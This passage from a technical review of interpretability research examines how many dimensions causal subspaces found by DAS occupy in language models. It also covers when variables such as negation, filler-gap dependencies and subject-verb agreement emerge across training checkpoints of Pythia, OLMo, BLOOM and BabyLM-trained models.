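| Swap | Share of answers that changed to the painting's color |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference between the averages, one direction | 0.583 |
| DAS, rank 1 | 0.883 |
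| DAS, rank 2 | 0.967 |
| DAS, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 |

The scores need to be compared with the first row, where swapping a random direction scores 0.583. One learned direction covers 72% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, and two cover 92%. The baseline is surprisingly high, because a random direction carries only a tiny part of the difference between two vectors with 2,048 entries. Steele and colleagues attribute it to the painting's color leaking through whichever direction they swap. Perhaps the model also favored that color on many items before any swap.

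The table reports one run, which suggests that Qwen needs two to four dimensions. Over three runs with different seeds, rank 1 averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, so one direction was enough in the best run. This spread is as large as the gain from rank 1 to rank 4.

In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a rank-1 subspace reached 1.00, against baselines of 0.58 and 0.70. Each result again comes from a single run. Three runs of Qwen differ from one another about as much as Qwen differs from Pythia, so these results don't establish that Qwen stores the variable in more dimensions than the other two families do.

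In the second row of the table, swapping along the line between the two averages did no better than chance. This is odd because the argument about averages makes that line the obvious place for a binary variable. DAS found a different direction that works. The model may normally use that direction, or swapping along it may act through a pathway that is usually inactive. The study has no control task with arbitrary answers, which could have helped to show which explanation is right.

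### The smallest rank changes with the test

Steele and colleagues do have a more demanding test, which is whether a subspace trained on one type of context also works for others. They trained a subspace of rank 8 on hypothetical statements, for example, and applied it unchanged to beliefs and to statements about the past. They scored the result as

transfer index = (cross-type rate − random rate) / (within-type rate − random rate)

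An index of 0 means the subspace does no better on other types than a random subspace of the same size, and an index of 1 means it works as well on them as on its own type. For example, with a random rate of 0.37 and a within-type rate of 1.00, a cross-type rate of 0.83 gives an index of 0.73. An index of 0.7 or more counts as evidence of one shared mechanism, a threshold set before the test was run.

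| Model | Index at rank 8, average (range over three seeds) | Index at rank 4 | Effect of reducing the rank to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.78) | 0.79 | Falls by 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.885 (0.882 to 0.889) | 0.82 | Falls by 0.22 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.74) | 0.71 | As good or better (0.75) |

All three averages pass the threshold, but the lowest run in Qwen and the lowest in Falcon3 don't. The random subspaces changed 28 to 38% of answers, a smaller share than a single random direction changed in the earlier test. The floor evidently depends on how the researchers set up the items as well as on how much of the vector they swap.

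Pythia gives the clearest evidence about rank. One direction gave complete control over one type of context, but a subspace that works across types needed about four dimensions. Two were enough for Falcon3. The order of the families by number of dimensions needed therefore depends on the test. Qwen seems to need the most for a single type, while Pythia lost the most when the transfer test was limited to two dimensions.

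A geometric measurement supports a figure of about four. Steele and colleagues computed the average difference from reality for ten types of context (the nine plus the link between an actor and a character). These ten differences could span ten dimensions, but their effective rank was 4 to 5 in all three models, and one shared component accounted for about 40% of the variance. A rank above 1 is unsurprising because the variable has many values.

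The same study shows how a subspace can be sufficient without being exclusive. Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the color the model reports did so every time but never changed who got the object. A subspace trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, but it changed the reported color only 32% of the time.

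Both subspaces depend on the color and are at the same token. A researcher who looked only at the reported color would have found a subspace that controls it perfectly and might have concluded that the color is stored there. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the subspace for reporting also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule. The evidence for the separation again comes from one run per model.

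### Whether an answer is correct, in five models

Cho and colleagues swept the rank for another binary variable, whether an answer is correct. Besides DAS, they used two methods that people often cite as evidence for low rank, and they argue convincingly that neither can provide such evidence.

The first is steering, which adds a direction to the model's vectors while it generates text. In Qwen2-7B, steering with the direction from their probe changed the share of wrong answers from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction helps produce the model's answers, but it doesn't show how many other directions do too.

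They also tried erasure, which removes a direction and checks whether a linear classifier can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing one direction reduced the classifier to chance accuracy in all five models they tested. But with a binary variable, removing the direction between the two class averages makes those averages equal, so a linear classifier has no difference in averages to use. Removing one direction can therefore be enough even if the mechanism has eight dimensions.

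Another erasure method works in rounds, each removing one direction that predicts the label. After 32 rounds, classifiers still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance) in Qwen2-7B and 0.58 in GPT-2. Taken at face value, the previous method gives a rank of 1 and this one gives a rank above 32.

Cho and colleagues conclude that only DAS bounds the rank, because it restricts the swap to a chosen number of dimensions. The table gives the AUC they report at each rank.

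| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | **0.762** | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | **0.784** | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.943 | **0.944** | **0.944** | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | **0.927** | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | **0.916** | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

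The best score in every model is at five dimensions or fewer, and the paper reports that four of the five models do worse at 32 dimensions. It infers from this that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

The differences in score between ranks are too small to establish the variable's exact rank. A one-dimensional subspace scores within 0.011 of the best rank in all five models, and these runs used only one seed. GPT-2 scores highest at rank 5 and GPT-2 Large at rank 1, but GPT-2's scores fall, rise, fall and rise as the rank increases, which looks like noise. The table is consistent with a rank of 1 in every model.

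A bigger problem with calling this a causal rank is that Cho and colleagues ran the search on vectors already extracted from the models, and tested whether a swap changed a classifier's prediction rather than the language model's own answer. The sweep therefore bounds the number of dimensions a classifier needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the language model could use more dimensions, or different ones.

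### Why scores fall at higher ranks

Cho and colleagues argue that the decline at higher ranks is evidence against correctness being spread over many directions, because adding dimensions would then at worst make no difference. Their clearest evidence comes from a separate sweep in 11 models, using probes instead of swaps. They selected the directions with partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions that vary with the labels. Scores peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model and then fell, from 0.758 to 0.621 in GPT-2 and from 0.951 to 0.939 in Qwen2.5 14B.

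A larger subspace contains at least as much information as any smaller one inside it. A classifier with 32 dimensions could ignore 27 of them and do as well as one with 5. Much the same is true of swaps, because the search could keep five good directions and add 27 along which the two inputs hardly differ. A fall in the score must therefore come from the search or from too little data. In their appendices, Cho and colleagues attribute the decline above 16 dimensions to overfitting, and they report that in GPT-2 the spread between splits of the data grew from 0.003 at one dimension to 0.034 at 32.

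The probe sweep doesn't measure how many dimensions the variable occupies. A linear classifier in an eight-dimensional subspace uses one weighted sum of the eight coordinates, which is equivalent to reading a single direction in the original space. The number of PLS dimensions controls how freely the method can choose that direction. With few dimensions it may miss a good direction, and with many it can overfit the training questions.

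Other results from the study fit this reading. Inside the subspace, assigning each answer to the class with the nearer average worked about as well as using a trained probe. Two methods that each yield one direction, linear discriminant analysis and PLS, scored 0.549 and 0.719 in GPT-2, so the choice of direction can matter more than the number of directions.

The best-scoring number of dimensions also varies with the dataset. At one layer of Qwen2 7B, it was 12 for *TruthfulQA*, 5 for a set of claims to verify, 3 for science questions and 2 for commonsense questions, although the variable was nominally the same each time. On the science questions, three dimensions scored only slightly higher than one (0.967 against 0.963).

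Repeating the sweep with twice as many questions could show whether the limit comes from the model or the sample. If the peak moved to a higher rank or the decline became shallower, the limit came from the sample. Comparing scores on training and test questions would also help, since overfitting lowers only the test score.

### Larger ranks that researchers chose in advance

Some studies swap far more dimensions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used DAS to find which partial sums the model holds at each layer. Their subspaces had 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, out of a total of 4,608 across the vectors at all six tokens.

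Results were stable across the three subspace sizes, which suggests that 64 dimensions were enough. The sum of the first two numbers has 19 possible values, so the averages for those values span at most 18 dimensions. Pîslar and colleagues report no results below 64 dimensions, so their experiment doesn't show that the model needs a large subspace.

A large subspace can also make a test easier to pass. A swap for the total of all three numbers worked perfectly at every layer, even in the early layers, where the three numbers were still separate and no variable for the total existed yet. The averages for one number span at most nine dimensions, or 27 for all three. Swapping a 64-dimensional subspace could therefore transfer all three numbers at once, and the later layers would add them up to give the source's total.

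Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, fixed the rank even higher, at 512 dimensions for each of two variables, or 1,024 in total. They studied how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models answer questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The variables in their best causal model are the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units, both on a logarithmic scale.

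In Qwen3-4B, which has vectors of length 2,560, this is 40% of the space. Sasaki and colleagues repeated the experiment with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048, and the two difference variables did better than the alternatives each time. Since every causal model had the same total budget, this is reasonable evidence about which variables the models use, but not about how many dimensions those variables take. A difference between two numbers is a graded quantity, which could lie along a single line but could also need more dimensions. As Sasaki and colleagues note, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a line with circles.

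### Concept hierarchies and their many values

The best evidence for a larger rank comes from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026), which did vary the rank. It examines how models represent what a thing belongs to, across places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For example, Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia.

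They fitted a linear map from the vector for "Tokyo" to a later vector for "Japan", then inverted it, keeping only its k strongest components. This gave them a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To change the model's answer from Japan to Germany, they subtracted the "part of Japan" direction from the vector for "Tokyo" and added the "part of Germany" direction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, both the decoding of parents and the success of these edits were best when k was between about 150 and 250. Before this sweep, Sakata and colleagues had selected a rank for each model on separate data:

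| Model | Vector length | Selected rank | Share of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 160 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 192 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 256 | 5.0% |

The rank doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while its share of the vector stays between 4 and 5%. This roughly fits the variation view, in which the number of dimensions changes with vector length, but four models is a small sample. The difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, whose vectors are equally long, isn't evidence of a difference between families, because a rank of 192 is also within Llama's best range.

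These ranks are not comparable with the rank of a DAS swap. Each edit moves the vector along one direction, such as the one for Germany minus the one for Japan, but the rank is the size of the space that contains the directions for all parents. With many parents, that space can be large even if each edit is simple. The data for Llama 3.1 8B include 168 countries, whose averages could span 167 dimensions, along with 22 regions and 5 continents.

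If the number of values determined the rank, relations with more values should have peaked at higher ranks. Sakata and colleagues tested a related measure, the average number of children per parent, in 12 relations. It correlated with the best rank for decoding (0.65) but hardly at all with the best rank for edits (0.12). This measure differs from the number of values, since a hierarchy could have a few parents with many children each. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the number of values determines the rank, but it doesn't support a simple rule for the rank that matters causally.

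The edits also succeeded only 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Qwen3 14B, so the rank that gives the best result may reflect the method's errors as much as how the model stores the variable.

### Gains from non-linear maps

A variable might not fit in a linear subspace of any small rank. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition for interpretability methods, offers some evidence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two extensions of DAS in the part on causal variables, which uses the same tasks as Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. One extension passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that flattens large values, and the other adds a small neural network.

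The scores for Llama-3.1 8B are IIA in percent, averaged over layers and then at the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, continent | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 | 83 / 89 |
| City, country | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 | 70 / 78 |
| City, language | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 | 72 / 79 |
| Multiple choice, position of right option | 77 / 91 | not entered | 81 / 94 |
| Multiple choice, letter of right option | 94 / 100 | not entered | 95 / 100 |
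| Addition, carrying the one | 54 / 65 | 53 / 65 | not entered |

The gains are largest for the facts about cities, which have many possible values, and there are none for the carry, which has only two. This would make sense if a linear subspace were adequate for simple variables but less so for complicated ones. But the carry is a poor test case, because the model may not represent it at all.

The small network is more powerful than tanh but performed almost no better. Arad and colleagues also explain that the network is active only during training, so its gain might come from helping the search find a better subspace rather than from the model storing countries in a non-linear way.

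They warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls. Sufficiently flexible maps can fit any network, so it would be premature to conclude from these scores that city facts are stored non-linearly. The team entered no results for Gemma and only multiple-choice results for Qwen, so the comparison can't show whether model families differ.

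### What the rank depends on

The number of values a variable can take seems to affect how many dimensions it needs, although none of these studies isolates that effect. One direction is enough, or nearly enough, for grammatical number, for context versus memory, and for telling right answers from wrong ones. Days of the week take two dimensions, types of context about four, and a large hierarchy of concepts more than a hundred. The two-valued variables in Alpaca are an exception, taking up 5 to 10% of the space. However, that figure comes from boundaries learned in training, and a sweep of fixed ranks might have found a smaller subspace that works.

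Differences between families are much harder to find. The family that needs the most dimensions varies across the sweeps in Qwen, Pythia and Falcon3, and the families' peaks for correctness differ by less than the noise. For binary variables, the convergence view predicts this agreement, but the argument about averages also predicts it for networks that have nothing else in common.

The choice of test has the best-documented effect on the rank. Changing the test moved the rank from 1 to about 4 in one Pythia model, and changing the questions moved the peak from rank 2 to rank 12 in one Qwen model. Comparing families therefore requires using the same test, data and series of ranks in each model.

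A variable with many values would make that comparison more informative. Researchers could take the country of a city, restrict the data to 2, 4, 16 and then 64 countries, and find the smallest rank that works each time in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. If the models store countries in similar ways, this rank should grow similarly in all three. If it followed the limit of m − 1 for m countries in every model, the agreement would reflect the arithmetic more than the models. If the ranks matched but stayed well below that limit, the match would be hard to explain without a shared structure.

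## When does the variable appear during training?

Two trained models can have the same variable at the same depth and in the same number of dimensions, yet have learned it at different times or in different ways. To compare how they learned it, researchers repeat the search on training checkpoints and record when and where swaps begin to work. Few have done this with learned subspaces, and most of the evidence is about grammar in models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

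### Negation and missing objects in Pythia-1B

Arora and colleagues searched checkpoints of Pythia-1B for two variables. The first is whether the subject of a sentence is negated, which determines whether the sentence can continue with "any". After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model should give "any" a higher probability than "some". If "The" replaces "No", it should give "some" the higher probability.

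In the finished model, this information makes several stops. It moves from the first word to "that" in early layers, to the auxiliary "has" in middle layers, and to the main verb "landed" in later layers, where the model predicts the next word. The stops appeared at different times:

- At step 1,000, swaps worked at the first word in every layer except the last, and at the main verb. The negation seems to have gone straight from one to the other near the top of the network.
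- At step 2,000, swaps also worked at the auxiliary in middle layers, and the effect at the first word had shrunk to the early layers.
- At step 3,000, "that" had become another stop.

The second variable concerns a filler-gap dependency, in which a word near the front of a clause (the filler) stands for something missing later (the gap). "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" still needs an object, such as "him". If "who" replaces "that", the sentence can end there with a period. At step 2,000, swaps worked at "that" or "who", at the word "the" right after it, and at the last word. Swaps at the verb "forged" worked only after step 10,000.

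Arora and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to move the information directly from the word that differs to the end of the sentence, and later adds stops in the middle layers. In their view, the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually. The negation task fits this description well, but the filler-gap task fits less well because its first stage already includes a stop at "the".

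DAS has some effect even at step 0, so an effect alone doesn't show when a variable appears. The positions that matter most in each layer are more informative. They were largely the same for DAS and the linear probe, whose training doesn't use the model's predictions, so the stages probably don't come from the search alone.

The stages also complicate comparisons of depth between models. At step 1,000, the negation stayed at the first word until almost the last layer, but by step 2,000 it left that word after the early layers. Two model families could therefore hold a variable at different depths because one has had more training, even if both would eventually use the same route.

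### Filler-gap sentences in a model trained on little text

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia uses one variable to handle filler-gap dependencies in different constructions. They used seven constructions, including questions ("Who did the man like"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization, which moves an object to the front for emphasis ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). They learned single directions from six constructions at a time and tested them on the seventh.

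At every position in sentences with one clause, the directions had a larger effect on the held-out construction than on two controls, one of which was subject-verb agreement. Pythia therefore seems to have a partly shared variable for a filler whose gap has not yet appeared, largely separate from subject number. The results were similar in the models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Directions worked better when the filler in the test sentences matched the training sentences in animacy ("who" or "what"), even though animacy doesn't change the structure of the sentence. Directions learned on other constructions also tended to help more with rare constructions than with common ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then relies on those mechanisms to handle rare ones. This is a claim about the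 order of learning, but their experiments used only fully trained models.

Desai and Nair (2026) report a replication on training checkpoints in *Filling in the Mechanisms*. They used a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words that approximate what an English-speaking child hears or reads by age 12. They searched 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, at every layer and six positions, with at least six random seeds. They compared questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it.

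The reported log odds-ratio at the best layer was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. It passed 8 at around 50 million and reached 10.6 for questions at 100 million. The table gives all four combinations at 100 million tokens.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

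A direction worked better within its own construction than across constructions. The difference averaged 1.33 over all 19 checkpoints but was about 3.2 at the end, based on the figures in the table. The model was evidently not merging the two constructions into one variable as it learned, at least over these checkpoints.

The results offer little support for the idea that the variable appears first in common constructions and is then reused in rare ones. The effects within each construction were almost equal at 100 million tokens, despite the large difference in frequency. Directions also transferred better from topicalization to questions than the reverse, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had expected. There was already a hint of this in the finished Pythia models, where topicalization gained surprisingly little from the other constructions given how rare it is. It is unclear whether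 the asymmetry lasts, because the main text of the BabyLM study describes transfer as similar both ways after further training, while a figure caption describes the gap as persisting.

The size of these effects calls for some caution because the study has no control task with arbitrary answers. The score of 0.8 after 1 million tokens partly makes up for this, since it shows that the search could produce little effect in a model that had barely begun to learn. Desai and Nair call scores above 8 strong by comparison with CausalGym's scores for large Pythia models. But CausalGym's scores are averages over layers, while Desai and Nair report the score at the best layer, which can't be lower than the average over the same layers. Their threshold is therefore lenient, and the figure of 50 million tokens for a strong effect depends on it.

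### Stages or a smooth rise

The BabyLM scores rose steadily, while the mechanisms in Pythia-1B appeared in stages. Both findings may be right, because the maximum over layers can rise smoothly while positions join the mechanism one at a time. The invented example below uses a model with four layers. Each cell gives the effect at a position, with the layers where swaps work in parentheses.

| Checkpoint | First word | Auxiliary | Last word | Maximum |
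|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (layers 1–3) | 0 | 3 (layer 4) | 3 |
| 2 | 5 (layers 1–3) | 0 | 5 (layer 4) | 5 |
| 3 | 7 (layer 1) | 7 (layers 2–3) | 7 (layer 4) | 7 |
| 4 | 9 (layer 1) | 9 (layers 2–3) | 9 (layer 4) | 9 |

The auxiliary's score jumps from 0 to 7 at checkpoint 3, but the overall maximum rises by 2 each time. The maximum at the first word alone rises in the same way. It doesn't show that the first word loses its effect in layers 2 and 3, because layer 1 has the highest score both before and after that change. CausalGym's summary score would also be 3, 5, 7 and 9. Arora and colleagues could see the stages because they plotted every position and layer separately.

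A smooth rise in the score may also come from the model's growing confidence. In the lowest layers, swapping the whole vector at the word where two sentences differ gives a log odds-ratio that mainly measures how differently the model treats the two sentences. If the model favors the right continuation by 2 to 1 after each sentence, the score is log(2 × 2), or 1.4. At 5 to 1 it is 3.2, and at 50 to 1 it is 7.8. The score could rise this much without any change in the route the information takes through the model.

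Widely spaced checkpoints have the opposite effect, making a gradual change look sudden. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that appears "abruptly" could have taken up to 1,000 steps. A stop that grew steadily from step 1,100 to step 1,900 would look like a jump between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Even a single component can seem to develop suddenly or gradually, depending on the measurement. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed an attention head in Pythia-160M that helps with the indirect object task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head attends from the last token to the second "John" and makes "John" a less likely answer. It directed under 1% of its attention to that name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, close to the final 93%. But at step 3,000 its direct effect on the score for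 "John" was only about a fifth of its final strength (−1.34, compared with −6.22), and the rest of that growth took much longer.

"Staged" is therefore a reasonable description of the route in Pythia-1B at this spacing of checkpoints. It is still unclear whether the BabyLM model also added stops one at a time, but its scores at each position and layer could show this.

### Steps, tokens and shares of a run

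Comparing when the variable appears in different models requires a common measure of training progress. Each of Pythia's 143,000 steps covers about 2.1 million tokens. The BabyLM model was trained on ten passes through its corpus, for a total of about 1 billion tokens. The table shows both on the same scales.

| Event | Pythia steps, or the equivalent | Tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
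| Pythia-1B, negation: first effects | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Pythia-1B, negation: "that" joins | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1B, filler-gap: first stage | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1B, filler-gap: main verb joins | after 10,000 | over 21 billion | over 7% |
| BabyLM, questions: effect of about 3 | 5 | 10 million | 1% |
| BabyLM, questions: effect above 8 | 24 | 50 million | 5% |
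| BabyLM, questions: effect of 10.6 | 48 | 100 million | 10% |

Whether the BabyLM model or Pythia-1B was first depends on whether training is measured in tokens or as a share of the whole run. The BabyLM model had a strong filler-gap effect after reading about 1/84 as many tokens as Pythia-1B had read at its first stage. As a share of the run, Pythia-1B was earlier, at 1.4% compared with 5%.

Neither way of measuring training time is entirely fair. A model updates its weights once per step, however many tokens the step covers. With batches of Pythia's size, 100 million tokens allow only 48 updates, whereas batches of 16,000 tokens would allow more than 6,000. Pythia-1B still scored close to chance on subject-verb agreement after 128 million tokens (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025, *Crosscoding Through Time*). It had made only about 64 updates by then, so the low score doesn't show that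 Pythia learns less from each sentence than the BabyLM model does.

The tasks differ too. The BabyLM questions are short, such as "What did the doctor do", while in CausalGym's sentences a whole clause and a prepositional phrase come between "who" and its gap. The BabyLM corpus contains a lot of conversation and simplified writing, where short questions are common. The first 100 million tokens are the model's first pass through the corpus, so repeated text affects only the later checkpoints, up to 1 billion tokens.

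Even for a single model, whether learning appears to slow down or speed up depends on the scale of the token axis. The BabyLM effect grew by about 0.24 per million tokens between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and by about 0.05 per million between 50 million and 100 million, so on a linear axis learning is fastest at the start and then slows. Learning speeds up on a logarithmic axis, because the effect grew by about 0.7 per doubling of the text in the first period and 2.6 in the second. A claim that a variable emerged suddenly should therefore specify which scale was used.

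### Subject number in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues come closest to comparing timing between families. They tracked subject-verb agreement in three models of about a billion parameters, each trained by a different group on different text. The models include OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and BLOOM, which is multilingual. The dates in the table are for accuracy, not for a variable found by a search.

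| Model | First clear jump in accuracy | Accuracy levels off | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | between 128 million and 4 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion | 33 billion | 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |

(Their total for Pythia counts each step as 2.0 million tokens, slightly below the figure used above.)

All three models began to get agreement right within their first few billion tokens. Their starting points differ much more as a share of training, since 6 billion tokens is 1.8% of BLOOM's run and 2 billion is only 0.07% of OLMo's. If timing depended on that share, OLMo's first jump should have come after tens of billions of tokens. The number of tokens therefore predicts when agreement begins better than the share of training does, which fits the convergence view.

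The points at which accuracy levels off fit that view less well, because they range from 4 to 55 billion tokens. Some of this spread may come from the tests, since Bayazit and colleagues used an English benchmark for Pythia and OLMo and a multilingual one for BLOOM. They identified the turning points from plots of accuracy and of similarity between checkpoints.

Within one model, agreement also appears at different points in training for different kinds of sentence. Pythia-1B learned agreement with irregular plurals, such as "women", by about 1 billion tokens, but agreement across a distracting clause only by about 4 billion. Two teams studying the same model could therefore disagree about when "subject number" appears because they tested different sentences.

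A model's accuracy on a task is probably a rough guide to when a linear search would succeed, since the best linear map in Pythia-410M improved roughly in line with accuracy on the indirect object task. But a model could get simple agreement right before it has any general variable for grammatical number.

### When a state first hurts and later helps

Dating a variable's appearance means assuming that it keeps the same function from then on. Dahiya and Blondin found a case where it did not. Their prompts include "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", after which the model should prefer two-digit numbers above 23. They replaced the whole residual-stream state at the token "23" with the state from a prompt that had a different starting year, and measured the change in the task score.

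| Pythia model | Change at step 1,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| 410M | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| 1B | +0.319 | −0.732 |

At step 1,000, all three models did better with the wrong year in place, but by the end of training they depended heavily on the right one. The 410M model was already correct more often than not at step 1,000, so a model doesn't have to fail at the task to do better with the wrong year.

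Dahiya and Blondin studied a similar reversal more closely in the indirect object task. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, John, to the correct answer, Mary. In the 160M model, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000, even while its general text prediction was improving. Replacing the state at the second "John" raised the average preference for Mary by 0.95 at that step but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training.

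Their explanation is that some attention heads copy the repeated name early in training, while the head that suppresses it becomes active later. To test this, they put the suppressing head's final weights into the early models. This closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences in the three models. The suppressing head is therefore a large part of what the early models lacked, but not all of it.

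For the names, random noise of the right size had almost the same effects as a state from another prompt (+0.92 and −4.13). The experiment therefore shows that disturbing the state first helps and later hurts, but not which variable in the state is responsible. The year result has the same limitation, because that swap also replaced everything stored at the token.

DAS could easily miss such a reversal. If a checkpoint used a variable with the wrong sign, the direction that carries the variable would score below zero, and gradient descent would move towards a different one. Reversing the direction wouldn't change the score, because a aᵀ is the same for a and −a. The DAS curve could stay positive throughout training even if the model's use of the variable changed sign. Whole-vector swaps involve no search, so reporting them alongside DAS would guard against this.

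Pythia models go through the same stages and normally read the same text in the same order, but the order doesn't produce the dip in accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine more runs of the 160M model with a different random seed, initial weights or data order, and accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to a low of 28% on average. The order may still affect the timing of the dip. Another 160M model, trained separately, reached its low point at step 2,850 instead of 2,000.

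### Stable algorithms and changing components

Events followed a similar order outside Pythia. In two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained independently, information about the repeated name was harmful at step 1,500, when the later suppressing heads still had almost no effect. By the end of training, both models relied on that information and on the suppressing heads, which were in different places in the two models. OLMo-1B showed the same reversal when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the repeated name, but the early effect was small (+0.04, compared with −5.14 at the end).

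This combination of a stable pattern and changing parts resembles the conclusion of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). According to Dahiya and Blondin's summary, the broad algorithm and the roles within it can stay the same over training and across model sizes, even when different components take over those roles. The reversal doesn't contradict this if the stability begins once the circuit has formed, because copying is in place before suppression and the early model therefore lacks the suppression role.

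The features behind subject-verb agreement also keep changing after accuracy has leveled off. Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the middle-layer states of several checkpoints with one shared list of 16,384 features, so that each feature can be compared between checkpoints. They estimated how much each feature contributes to correct agreement at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and expressed each contribution as a share of the feature's total.

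| What the feature responds to, in Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early features mostly respond to particular words or parts of words, and later ones to grammatical classes. Accuracy was above 90% from 4 billion tokens onward, but new features continued to gain importance until the end of training. Two checkpoints can therefore perform equally well while depending on different features.

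This doesn't necessarily mean that the variable for number moved. A single direction for "plural" could stay the same while the features that contribute to it change, and the crosscoder covers only one layer. The contributions are also estimated from gradients instead of measured with actual swaps, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of the features are partly subjective.

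In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split a layer's activations into many components and searched for a small set that is enough to preserve the model's predictions, rather than for one variable. They did this at eight checkpoints in seven models, including OLMo-1B and three sizes of Pythia. Sets chosen to preserve predictions retained a median of 6.6% of the available components, while sets chosen to reconstruct the activations retained 73%, so much of what varies in a layer has little influence on the next word.

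The selected sets distorted the predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models and OLMo, but less in EuroBERT-210M, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. This difference fits the variation view, but the difference in training task could explain it even if models of the same kind develop in the same way.

The results don't show when any concept first appears, despite the question in the title. Bernas and colleagues say their profiles are not onset times, because they set no threshold for sufficiency and don't follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next. A set that preserves all of a model's predictions must also carry far more than one variable.

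### Steering that starts late, and a carry that post-training doesn't supply

Interventions on emotions begin to work much later in training than interventions on grammar. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested when steering begins to work in CrystalCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, the researchers found a direction that separates scenes of anger from scenes of other emotions, added it to the model's upper layers, and had ChatGPT rate how angry the replies were. Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and remained harder to control.

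The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before steering worked. She and colleagues also found that the emotions became easier to separate linearly as training went on, and they conclude that having a concept and being steerable along a straight direction develop separately. If so, a linear search would detect the variable only after the model had acquired the ability.

Parts of the set-up could also have made the variable seem to appear later than it did. The researchers used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, but the best strength differed considerably between models and may also differ between checkpoints. ChatGPT graded replies using a steered reply from the fully fine-tuned final model as the example of a 10, which favors late checkpoints that produce similar text. The researchers also fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it. The 68% figure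 is best read as the point in training when one steering method began to work, and it isn't comparable with the 1% or 2% of Pythia's training at which a learned swap first had an effect.

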